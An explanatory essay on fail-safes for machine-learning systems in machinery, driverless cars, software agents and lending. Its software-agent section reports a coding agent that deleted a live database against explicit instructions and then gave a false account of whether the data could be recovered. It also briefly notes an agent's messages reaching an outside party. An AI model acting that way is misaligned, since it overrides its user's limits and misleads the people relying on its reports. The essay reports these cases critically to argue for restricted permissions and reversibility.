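A model's probabilities can also be wrong on familiar kinds of input. They are well calibrated if, for example, the model is right in 99% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 99%. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that builders calibrate every learned component, and notes that this takes fairly little data. But those data should match what the system will meet in use as closely as possible, so calibration helps little in conditions that nobody foresaw. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving confident wrong answers.

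Refusal also requires time for a person to decide instead, and some systems do not have it. A person can review a loan application tomorrow, but a car cannot wait while someone studies an unclear camera image. When decisions take milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh think the only suitable options are ones that bring the operation to a reasonable stop, as a dead man's switch does. Even when there is time, referring a case to a person helps only if that person does better than the model would have.

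### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A safer system would check whether an input is familiar before relying on the model's confidence. It may check for single unfamiliar objects, such as a kind of vehicle absent from the training data, or check whether it is within its operating domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. The National Academies give the example of a car that should drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. The car could use satellite positioning to locate itself and a camera to check for fog. But if the fog detector is itself a learned model, its errors become errors in the safety check.

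Novelty is hard to detect because a network learns only the features its training task requires. If the cars in the training data differ in colour and shape but never in how they move, the network may be unable to represent unusual movement, so an ordinary-looking car that moves strangely would seem normal. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes a similar problem. He and a colleague trained an image classifier on six categories from a standard collection of photographs, then gave it pictures from four others. The network represents each picture as a point in an internal space, and training had moved the six known categories away from the centre. Most of the new pictures stayed near the centre, but many landed among the known categories, where no method that relied on those internal features could pick them out.

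Dietterich reports major improvements since then, thanks to large vision models that learn from far more varied data. But he says no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty, and the National Academies agree. They add that novelty detectors are hard to test, because a builder who collects unfamiliar examples will usually want to train the model on them, which makes them familiar. Engineers can keep some examples out of training for testing, but they have to assume that these are typical of the surprises to come, and they cannot check that assumption before the system goes into use.

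Even a very good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if departures from the operating domain are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of departures and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary checks, and that one check in 10,000 involves a departure. A million checks will then include 100 departures, of which the monitor catches 99, and 999,900 ordinary checks, which produce 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more departures.

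The value of such a monitor depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm stops a factory or calls someone to a screen, people may well start to ignore the monitor or switch it off. If an alarm only slows a vehicle a little, ten thousand false alarms in a million checks might be acceptable. The National Academies favour mild responses like this. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is new to the system and looks able to move, the car should leave a wide gap. These responses cause little disruption when the alarm is false, and several of them help the system check whether the alarm is false.

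### Handing control to something simpler

In the Simplex design, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, a complex controller runs a machine most of the time and a much simpler one stands by. A monitor keeps checking whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from its current position and speed, and switches control to it just before that becomes impossible. Engineers need to prove that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work, but they don't need to prove anything about the complex controller, so it can be a learned model that nobody fully understands. TR 5469 describes the same arrangement without using the name, and allows the backup to be as basic as cutting the power.

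The monitor must switch to the simple controller while there is still room to stop safely. Suppose a driverless shuttle travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It takes 10 seconds and 100 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take a second to respond, the shuttle covers another 20 metres first. The monitor must therefore hand over while the nearest fixed obstacle is at least 120 metres away, even though nothing yet looks wrong. If it waited until 60 metres, the simple controller would take over too late to prevent a crash.

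Another arrangement, which some engineers call a safety cage, leaves the learned controller in charge but limits the commands it can give. If the limits are too tight, the system will behave like the limiter and the builder will gain nothing from machine learning. For some machines, engineers can calculate a region that the machine will not leave even under the worst commands the limits allow. According to TR 5469, regions calculated this way are usually conservative, so the machine performs less well than it safely could.

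A Simplex design depends on the monitor having accurate information. If the monitor measures the shuttle's distance to an obstacle with the same learned vision system that guides the complex controller, one mistake can make both fail. A separate radar would be better. Builders also need a simple controller that can do the job, or at least end it safely. Brakes can stop a shuttle safely, but no short and provably correct program can take over a medical diagnosis halfway through. The only fallback may be to refuse and call a doctor, and a patient can still come to harm if no doctor is free.

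### Adding a second system

Duplication, the usual safeguard for aircraft, can also help machines that, unlike aircraft in flight, have a safe state. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways controlled signals with two separately written programs, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. The system did not have to determine which program was wrong. The method fails only when both programs make the same mistake at the same time.

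Two channels can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000). But if 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a flaw in a shared specification, these shared failures occur 50 times in a million demands (0.05 × 0.001). The other failures coincide about 0.9 times in a million, or (0.95 × 0.001)², which brings the total to about 51 in a million.

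The pair is therefore about twenty times better than a single channel, rather than the thousand times expected from simple multiplication. A third channel with the same weakness would help very little, because the 50 shared failures would remain. Engineers would gain more by finding and removing what the channels have in common.

After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the Therac-25's manufacturer blamed a microswitch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner suspect that someone had used this kind of arithmetic, multiplying the switch's failure rate by those of the other interlocks. The calculation left out the software, and more patients later received overdoses.

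The 5% in the example above is only an assumption, but there is experimental evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed the required 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

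Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas the paper's statistics imply that this would have happened on about 126 if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Attending the same university does not explain the shared faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some faults came from the same mistake in reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

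Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had used a single problem, that the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and that most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may improve reliability less than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued more generally that for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment could establish that separately written versions fail independently, because the failures would be too rare to count.

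Learned models probably share more of their failures than the students' programs did, because builders often train them on the same data with similar methods. TR 5469 suggests varying the teams, the training data, the rules for labelling examples, the hardware and the sensors. In 1998, Bryson and Kime similarly advised giving the monitoring program a substantially different architecture.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using large language models to generate many programs from one specification. This makes extra versions cheap enough to remove the old objection about cost, but Knight and Leveson's objection still applies. Ten programs from the same language model have, in effect, one author, so there is less reason to expect independent mistakes from them than from 27 students. A builder who wants an independent check should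 at least use a different model, and preferably something that is not a language model.

### What safety standards accept

These mechanisms help, but the National Academies conclude that current learned components still fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems. An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while the most critical subsystems in other fields have to fail less often than once in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a car can misread many images without hitting anything. Still, the gap is so large that engineers cannot simply wait for more accurate models, and the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

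They trace part of the problem to how models are trained. Minimising average error makes a model more accurate on common cases but less accurate on rare ones, where accidents tend to happen. They therefore want builders to divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and to verify the model's accuracy in each. Dangerous scenarios would need lower error rates than harmless ones.

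Dietterich describes tools that make this more practical. One, called AdvSim, changes the behaviour of other road users in a simulation until the self-driving software fails. In the study he cites, this increased collisions by 376%. The developers then trained the software on these difficult cases as well as the original data, which brought the collision rate down to 17.7%. That is far higher than the rate in ordinary driving because the simulated situations are designed to cause failures. Another tool searches for conditions in which a model is likely to fail. In tests of a runway-detection system, 57.2% of the tool's samples were failures, compared with 0.6% of random samples. Engineers can therefore learn much more from the same number of tests, but only about conditions their simulator can represent.

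Road tests alone would take too long for many builders. In one of Dietterich's examples, a lorry on a freeway must cause no more than one death in 100 million hours. A single lorry would take more than 11,000 years to drive that many hours. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in a little over a year, but by then the builder would probably have updated the model, and it is unclear how much of the old evidence would apply to the new one.

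The National Academies also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and seldom work together. According to their report, some machine-learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks". If this is right, the most urgent task is to get builders to use methods that safety engineers already have, since several of these require no breakthrough in AI.

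International standards have only begun to address how a learning system can be made to fail safely. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can supplement them with additional methods. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. The report puts deep learning models in Class II or III and notes that some safety standards forbid AI altogether.

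TR 5469 also grades uses of the technology, from level A, where AI forms part of a safety-related system, to level D, where it is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. Class III technology is acceptable only at level D. Systems that continue to learn while in use are also restricted to level D, because the other levels allow learning only during development. Matthias's lift, which changed its own settings after leaving the factory, could therefore comply if something else controlled its brakes and doors. For a builder with an opaque model, the report's most practical advice is to keep the model out of the safety function and protect people with something simpler.

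The same two organisations are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes the first part as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. It covers AI inside a safety function, safety functions without AI that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second part, according to DIN, gives guidance on the same three cases. The third will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the notice for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. TR 5469 itself describes risks and possible methods but sets no requirements for builders.

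## What do fail-safes require when AI runs machinery or software?

The international requirements for AI in safety functions are still unfinished, but plant operators already have official advice. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology covers the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams, power grids and wastewater plants. The four principles are that operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a task needs AI at all, set up ways of governing and testing it, and build safety and security practices into whatever they install.

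The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a fail-safe mechanism that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output can get before this happens. They should also update their existing safety and emergency procedures with steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. The aim is for AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations".

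Suppose a model at a sewage plant, Bryson's original example, controls the blowers that pump air into a tank where bacteria break down the waste. Sewage keeps arriving whether or not the model works, and the bacteria need oxygen, so switching everything off would be a poor safe state, unlike stopping a train with a railway brake. A timer that runs the blowers at a fixed rate would waste electricity but keep the treatment going. The plant then has to maintain the timer, and its staff have to remember how to work without the model. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills.

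CISA and its partners advise operators to set safe bounds for each device and to record a known good state, so they can tell when to restore a system from backup. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change control settings directly, a crossed safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor could be the signal to bring in an operator, although people sometimes miss the errors they are meant to catch.

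The agencies' bluntest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Such models can produce plausible but false information, and an operator might act on it. A plant could still use one for tasks such as summarising maintenance records, as long as the model doesn't make safety decisions, such as when to shut a valve.

One of their simpler recommendations is to send data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI standing access to that network. A model that predicts when a pump will fail needs the pump's readings, but not the ability to operate it. Its mistakes may still be expensive, since staff might replace a good pump or keep a bad one, but the model cannot cause an accident by issuing a command.

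The guidance is voluntary and meant for owners and operators. It affects builders mainly through contracts, since the agencies tell operators to ask suppliers for a way to disable AI features, for products that work without a constant internet connection, and for a warning if the AI turns out to give improper advice. The agencies also hold that humans are ultimately responsible for safety and make the tools that ensure it, and that "this is no different for AI tools", a view similar to the one Bryson and Kime held in 1998.

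### Google's cooling controller

Google had put a system with many of these features into its data centres seven years earlier. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings, which staff checked and applied. The staff found this too much work and asked whether the program could make the changes itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting controller.

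Every five minutes, the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The controller discards low-confidence actions and those that would break safety limits set by the data centre's operators, then picks the remaining action that should use the least energy. It sends its instructions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out. The second check is useful because conditions on site may differ from the central program's assumptions. For example, the local system could reject an instruction that relies on a pump staff have just taken out for repair.

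If the AI breaks a safety limit anyway, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Staff can also leave AI mode at any time, and the cooling then runs on the ordinary on-site rules. The transfer is gradual because a sudden change of settings could cause problems. As at the sewage plant, the safe state is a less efficient version of normal service, since the servers would overheat if the cooling stopped.

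Gamble and Gao report that these precautions limited the savings, because the team deliberately kept the controller within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still describes the system as Google's way of managing its cooling. But the published results cover energy use, not how often the backup had to take over or whether it ever failed to. They are good evidence that a builder can save energy with this kind of design, but weaker evidence that the design prevents accidents.

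The second check depends on its sensors, so a faulty thermometer that both layers rely on could make both fail. Comparing AI output with other sensors, including the operator's own senses, as the agencies advise, would help. Google's controller is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice on human decisions, because its purpose was to remove routine human approval. Google could reasonably reply that staff set the limits and can intervene between five-minute cycles, though that reply would not work for a machine that can do serious damage in a second.

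### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machinery in the European Union must comply with Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers safety components, parts that perform a safety function and whose failure would endanger people, such as the sensor that stops a press when a hand comes too close. Under the regulation, a safety component can consist entirely of software.

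If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving", the manufacturer cannot certify it alone, and an independent body must assess it. The Regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour never act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Its software must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

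The limit on movement is probably the easiest of these to meet, because an engineer can enforce it with a fence or a simple limiter without understanding the model. The term "self-evolving" is harder to apply. It clearly covers a component that keeps learning in the factory where it is used, but a manufacturer might argue that it excludes a model that stopped learning before it was sold. The Regulation does not cover road vehicles or software that controls no machinery.

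### Cars that stop in the road

Whether stopping makes a car safer depends on where it stops. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably hasn't reached a minimal risk condition. It would then count as a car that needs a human ready to take over, which is a lower level of automation than its maker claims.

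Systems that cannot stop safely need degraded modes, which provide reduced service instead of a complete halt. A car with a dirty sensor could slow down, avoid fast roads, or drive to the nearest parking space, and stop in its lane only as a last resort. Each mode requires some part of the system to keep working, so a builder has to decide which parts must survive which failures.

A power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested the degraded modes of Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also wait at the junction for remote staff to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

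Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator more detail. Requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended rides at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, seems to have counted each stop as a separate car when it described the event as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

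The city's account sounds much worse. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, and firefighters had to move a third at the burning substation that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

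The two accounts are compatible, because a fleet can resolve 96% of its stops without retrieval and still do serious harm with a few cars in the wrong places. SFMTA concedes that the city does not keep its records to judge self-driving cars, and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. But Waymo also told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address in that proceeding. That claim is hard to accept, because the hotline meant for firefighters was overloaded at the same time as the cars.

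### Why many stops are worse than one

If one car stops because of its own fault, other traffic can usually go round it, and a remote assistant can give it full attention. When hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, they compete for the same assistants, and the fleet can fail even though no individual car is faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day 10 requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes.

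The waiting cars can also block one another, since a car that has received its answer may be stuck behind one that has not. Smith saw this in pictures of the power cut and suggests that staff may need to free certain cars first. That is difficult if the software handles each car separately. Whatever stops the cars may also be why other people need the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire, when ambulances would be busiest and mobile networks might also be down.

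Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. A fail-safe that depends on human help can handle only so many requests, and a company can exceed that limit just by selling more of its product. The hazard was also foreseeable. According to Fortune (2025), the city's transport and fire officials had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis blocking traffic before the state approved the service's expansion. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, regarded the stoppages as a failure to manage the operation, not a fault in the driving software.

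Waymo has since added an alert for spikes in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole region as having no power so that its cars request help less often. The second change makes a backlog less likely, but it also removes some of the human checks that the company once thought necessary. Whether that is safe depends on how well the cars handle dark junctions alone. They crossed thousands in one day, which is encouraging, but that is too small a sample to reveal rare accidents.

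California tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and report immobilised vehicles. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company then has two minutes to order its cars to leave. Some provisions take effect in stages. The rules address the calls that went unanswered in December, but a car that has lost its connection or is blocked by another car will stay where it is even if the company sends the order on time.

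### Cars that do not stop when they should

Waymo had nearly the opposite problem on freeways in 2026. In May it suspended freeway rides while it worked on how its cars behaved around construction, FOX Business reported in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, a car might drive at speed into a construction zone because it had failed to recognise the zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

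On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo stressed that the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV was concerned that such incursions kept happening despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Both points are true, but the DMV's matters more for deciding whether to continue, because workers in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it.

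Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 20 November it announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recalls covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet, and the second fault was that cars failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals.

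During the power cut, the cars had detected a problem and waited for help. On the freeway, some cars apparently detected no problem, so a safeguard triggered by the car's own uncertainty could not have helped. A map of current closures sent to the cars from outside might help, as might a monitor that uses different sensors from the driving system, for the same reasons that a fallback controller should. Braking hard would be dangerous at freeway speed, so the car also needs to detect the closure early enough to change lanes or exit.

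Shrinking the operating domain did work. Waymo's cars kept serving city streets, but the company lost the use of roads where it could not yet show that they were safe. This is a degraded mode for a whole fleet, and it requires no new capability from the cars. Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before freeway rides can resume in California. In the meantime, it plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist on board.

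### Software agents

Interrupting an AI agent that works on computers can also do harm. Suppose an agent is moving £100 between two accounts and stops after taking the money from the first. The money is then in neither account. Database designers solved this problem long ago with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the program stops halfway, the database returns to the safe state it was in before the transfer.

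A transaction protects against unfinished work, but not against an agent that completes the wrong task. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that rolling the database back would not recover the data, but he tried it and it worked.

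Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring a backup easier, and add a mode in which users could plan changes with the agent without letting it carry them out. These are ordinary precautions in software engineering. The first would have prevented this loss, because an agent that works on a copy of the database can delete the entire copy without affecting customers.

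The case also shows why instructions are a poor substitute for restricted permissions. Lemkin's order to stop was more text that could influence the model's output but could not block a command. If the agent's account had lacked the right to delete live records, the database would have rejected any command to delete them. For industrial plants, CISA and its partners similarly want operators to test AI on separate equipment before it touches the real process, and to log its actions under an identity clearly distinct from any person's.

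An agent needs some permissions to be useful, so the next safeguard is to make its actions reversible. For example, a delete command can move records to a holding area for thirty days, and a program can save the old version of every file the agent edits. Backups cover what these measures miss, provided the agent can't reach them. If an agent has an administrator's password that also opens the backup store, one mistaken command could destroy both the data and the backups. A separate account should control the backups, and the people who run the system should practise restoring them. Fortunately, Lemkin tested the agent's claim about recovery instead of believing it.

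How often backups are made also matters. If the last copy dates from midnight and the loss happens at 5 p.m., restoring it still leaves 17 hours of work missing. A continuous log of changes can reduce this to minutes, though someone still has to find the moment just before the mistake.

Restoring a backup does not undo payments, publications or messages to outsiders. In the AISI incident, restoring the institute's own computers would not have withdrawn the messages that reached the software maintainer. Such actions therefore need limits set in advance, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted recipients or a person's approval.

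Approval has the same problem as Waymo's requests for confirmation. If a company has 100 agents that each ask permission ten times an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per request, each hour's 1,000 requests take more than eight hours to review. The company would need at least nine reviewers, or its reviewers would approve requests without reading them. If 95% of the actions are reversible and can go ahead without approval, one person can review the remaining 50 requests in 25 minutes.

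## What do fail-safes require when AI decides who gets credit?

In Bryson and Kime's card-fraud example, holding a suspicious payment until someone phones the customer is a fairly good safe state. The delay may embarrass the customer at the till, but the call usually establishes whether the payment is genuine, because the customer knows whether they made it. If the alarm was false, the payment goes through and nobody has lost much.

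A loan application has no safe default. An applicant who is wrongly refused may be unable to replace the car they drive to work, or may borrow from a more expensive lender. If the lender wrongly approves a loan, it loses money, and the borrower is left with a debt they cannot pay and a record that makes the next loan harder to get. Leaving the application undecided can also do harm, since a buyer may lose a house while waiting. A lender that refuses every doubtful applicant therefore protects only itself.

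When a lender decides on an application, nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay, and if the lender refuses, nobody will ever find out. Bryson and Kime mention programs that check the designs of electronic circuits. Manufacturers can find mistakes in that work when they build and test the circuit, but a lender has no such test for the people it refuses. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. Its records show a default rate of 5%, whether 20 or 200 of the 300 people it refused would have repaid. A model trained on those records has no outcomes for the people refused. The lender could get some by lending to a random sample of them, preferably starting with small loans, since some will default.

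### Approve, refuse or refer

Approving and refusing can both do harm, so the closest thing to a safe state is usually to refer the case to a person. This is the reject option again, but with a separate loss for each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant will default, *L* the loss if the lender approves someone who defaults, *G* the loss if it refuses someone who would have repaid, and *c* the cost of a review. Approving then costs *pL* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*G*. Referring the case costs *c* if the reviewer is always right.

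Suppose *L* is £5,000, *G* is £500 and *c* is £200. Approving is cheaper than a review when *p* is below 4%, because 4% of £5,000 is £200. Refusing is cheaper than a review when *p* is above 60%, because the applicant's chance of repaying is then below 40%, and 40% of £500 is £200. The lender should refer everyone in between. For an applicant with a *p* of 20%, for example, approving costs £1,000 on average, refusing costs £400 and referring costs £200.

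The £500 covers only the lender's lost profit. If a wrongful refusal also does £1,500 of harm to the applicant, *G* becomes £2,000, and refusing is cheaper than a review only when *p* is above 90%. A lender that ignores this harm will automatically refuse every applicant whose *p* is between 60% and 90%, although nearly four in ten of those near 60% would have repaid.

The assumption that reviewers are always right is too optimistic, and researchers have run experiments with loan officers to measure how often they are wrong. If reviewers instead approve one in ten of the applicants who will default and refuse one in ten of those who would repay, the expected cost of a referral is *c* + 0.1*pL* + 0.1(1 − *p*)*G*, and fewer cases are worth referring.

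| | Approve if *p* is | Refer if *p* is | Refuse if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's losses only, perfect reviewers | below 4% | 4% to 60% | above 60% |
| Applicant's harm included, perfect reviewers | below 4% | 4% to 90% | above 90% |
| Lender's losses only, reviewers wrong one time in ten | below 5.5% | 5.5% to 26% | above 26% |
| Applicant's harm included, reviewers wrong one time in ten | below 8.5% | 8.5% to 70% | above 70% |

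With the lender's own figures, reviewers' mistakes shrink the range for referral from 56 percentage points to about 21. A lender therefore has to measure how good its reviewers are before it can set sensible thresholds. It also needs to give them information the model did not have, for example from a conversation with the applicant, because a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and score has little basis for a better decision.

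The size of the loan also affects whether a human review is worth paying for. If the lender counts only its own losses, approving and refusing have the same expected cost, about £455, when *p* is about 9%. A review that cost more than this would never be worth buying, even from a perfect reviewer. For a phone contract on which the lender could lose £300 from a default or £30 from a wrongful refusal, the limit is only about £27. People who apply for small amounts are therefore the least likely to get a human reviewer, although a phone may matter a great deal to them. A builder could provide a degraded mode for these cases, such as a prepaid contract or one that requires a deposit.

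### Surnames and solar panels

The calculation leaves out how mistakes are spread across different groups of people. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project that used data from application forms to help decide which of the rural poor in India should get loans for solar panels. The data included applicants' surnames, which in that part of India strongly indicate religion and caste. Using surnames made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair.

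A lender that judged the model by accuracy alone would have kept the surname. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that the usual measure of error reflects the interests of the lender, who wants to approve only people likely to repay. They add that applicants want approval whatever their prospects, and that society wants the system not to discriminate against groups defined by, for example, gender or religion. This slightly oversimplifies applicants' interests, because a loan they cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. But a model can still do more harm as it becomes more accurate.

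Removing the surname would not solve the problem, because a model could learn much of the same pattern from other answers that may be correlated with religion and caste, such as the applicant's village. Varshney and Alemzadeh's remedy is a kind of safety reserve. The builder measures the harm from mistakes in each group and requires that the average for a protected group be no more than, say, 1.25 times the average for everyone else. If the model wrongly refuses 8% of creditworthy applicants from other groups, it may wrongly refuse at most 10% of those from the protected group.

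This check needs two things that lenders often lack. They have to know which group each applicant belongs to, so deleting that information to avoid discrimination can make discrimination harder to find. They also have to know who would have repaid, which their records do not show for anyone they refused. Without knowing this, a builder can still compare approval rates, but cannot tell from a difference in those rates alone how many refusals were mistakes.

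### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that denies credit, closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit to give the applicant its specific reasons, or tell them how to get those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender must name the factors it actually used, even if they seem odd, such as the age of the applicant's car (an example from the regulation's official commentary). It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

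The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the regulation, applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a complex model that prevents them from giving accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. Some lenders run a second program to estimate which factors most affected an opaque model's output. The bureau warned that such explanations are approximations, that lenders must be able to check them, and that checking may be impossible for the least interpretable models. The ability to give reasons is therefore a design requirement for builders, because a lender cannot add it afterwards with a form letter.

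A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), considered whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms when none was accurate. Under the existing commentary on Regulation B, lenders already could not tick the closest reason on the list if it was not the one they had used.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, together with 65 other documents, in CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The duty to give specific and accurate reasons is in the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted, so an American lender using a model it cannot explain is still breaking the rules. But the lender is less likely to face action from the bureau, which announced when it withdrew the circulars that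 it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require, partly because other federal agencies and the states could act instead.

Stating the reasons for refusing credit is a procedural safeguard that works only after the refusal. Congress and the courts expected it to discourage discrimination, help people correct mistakes in their files and teach them how to improve their credit. That teaching role is close to the duty to educate users that Bryson proposed for builders. But stating reasons does not give applicants a right to have a person reconsider their application. Nor can an applicant who learns that the reason was a short employment history tell from this whether the lender's model treats thousands of similar people unfairly.

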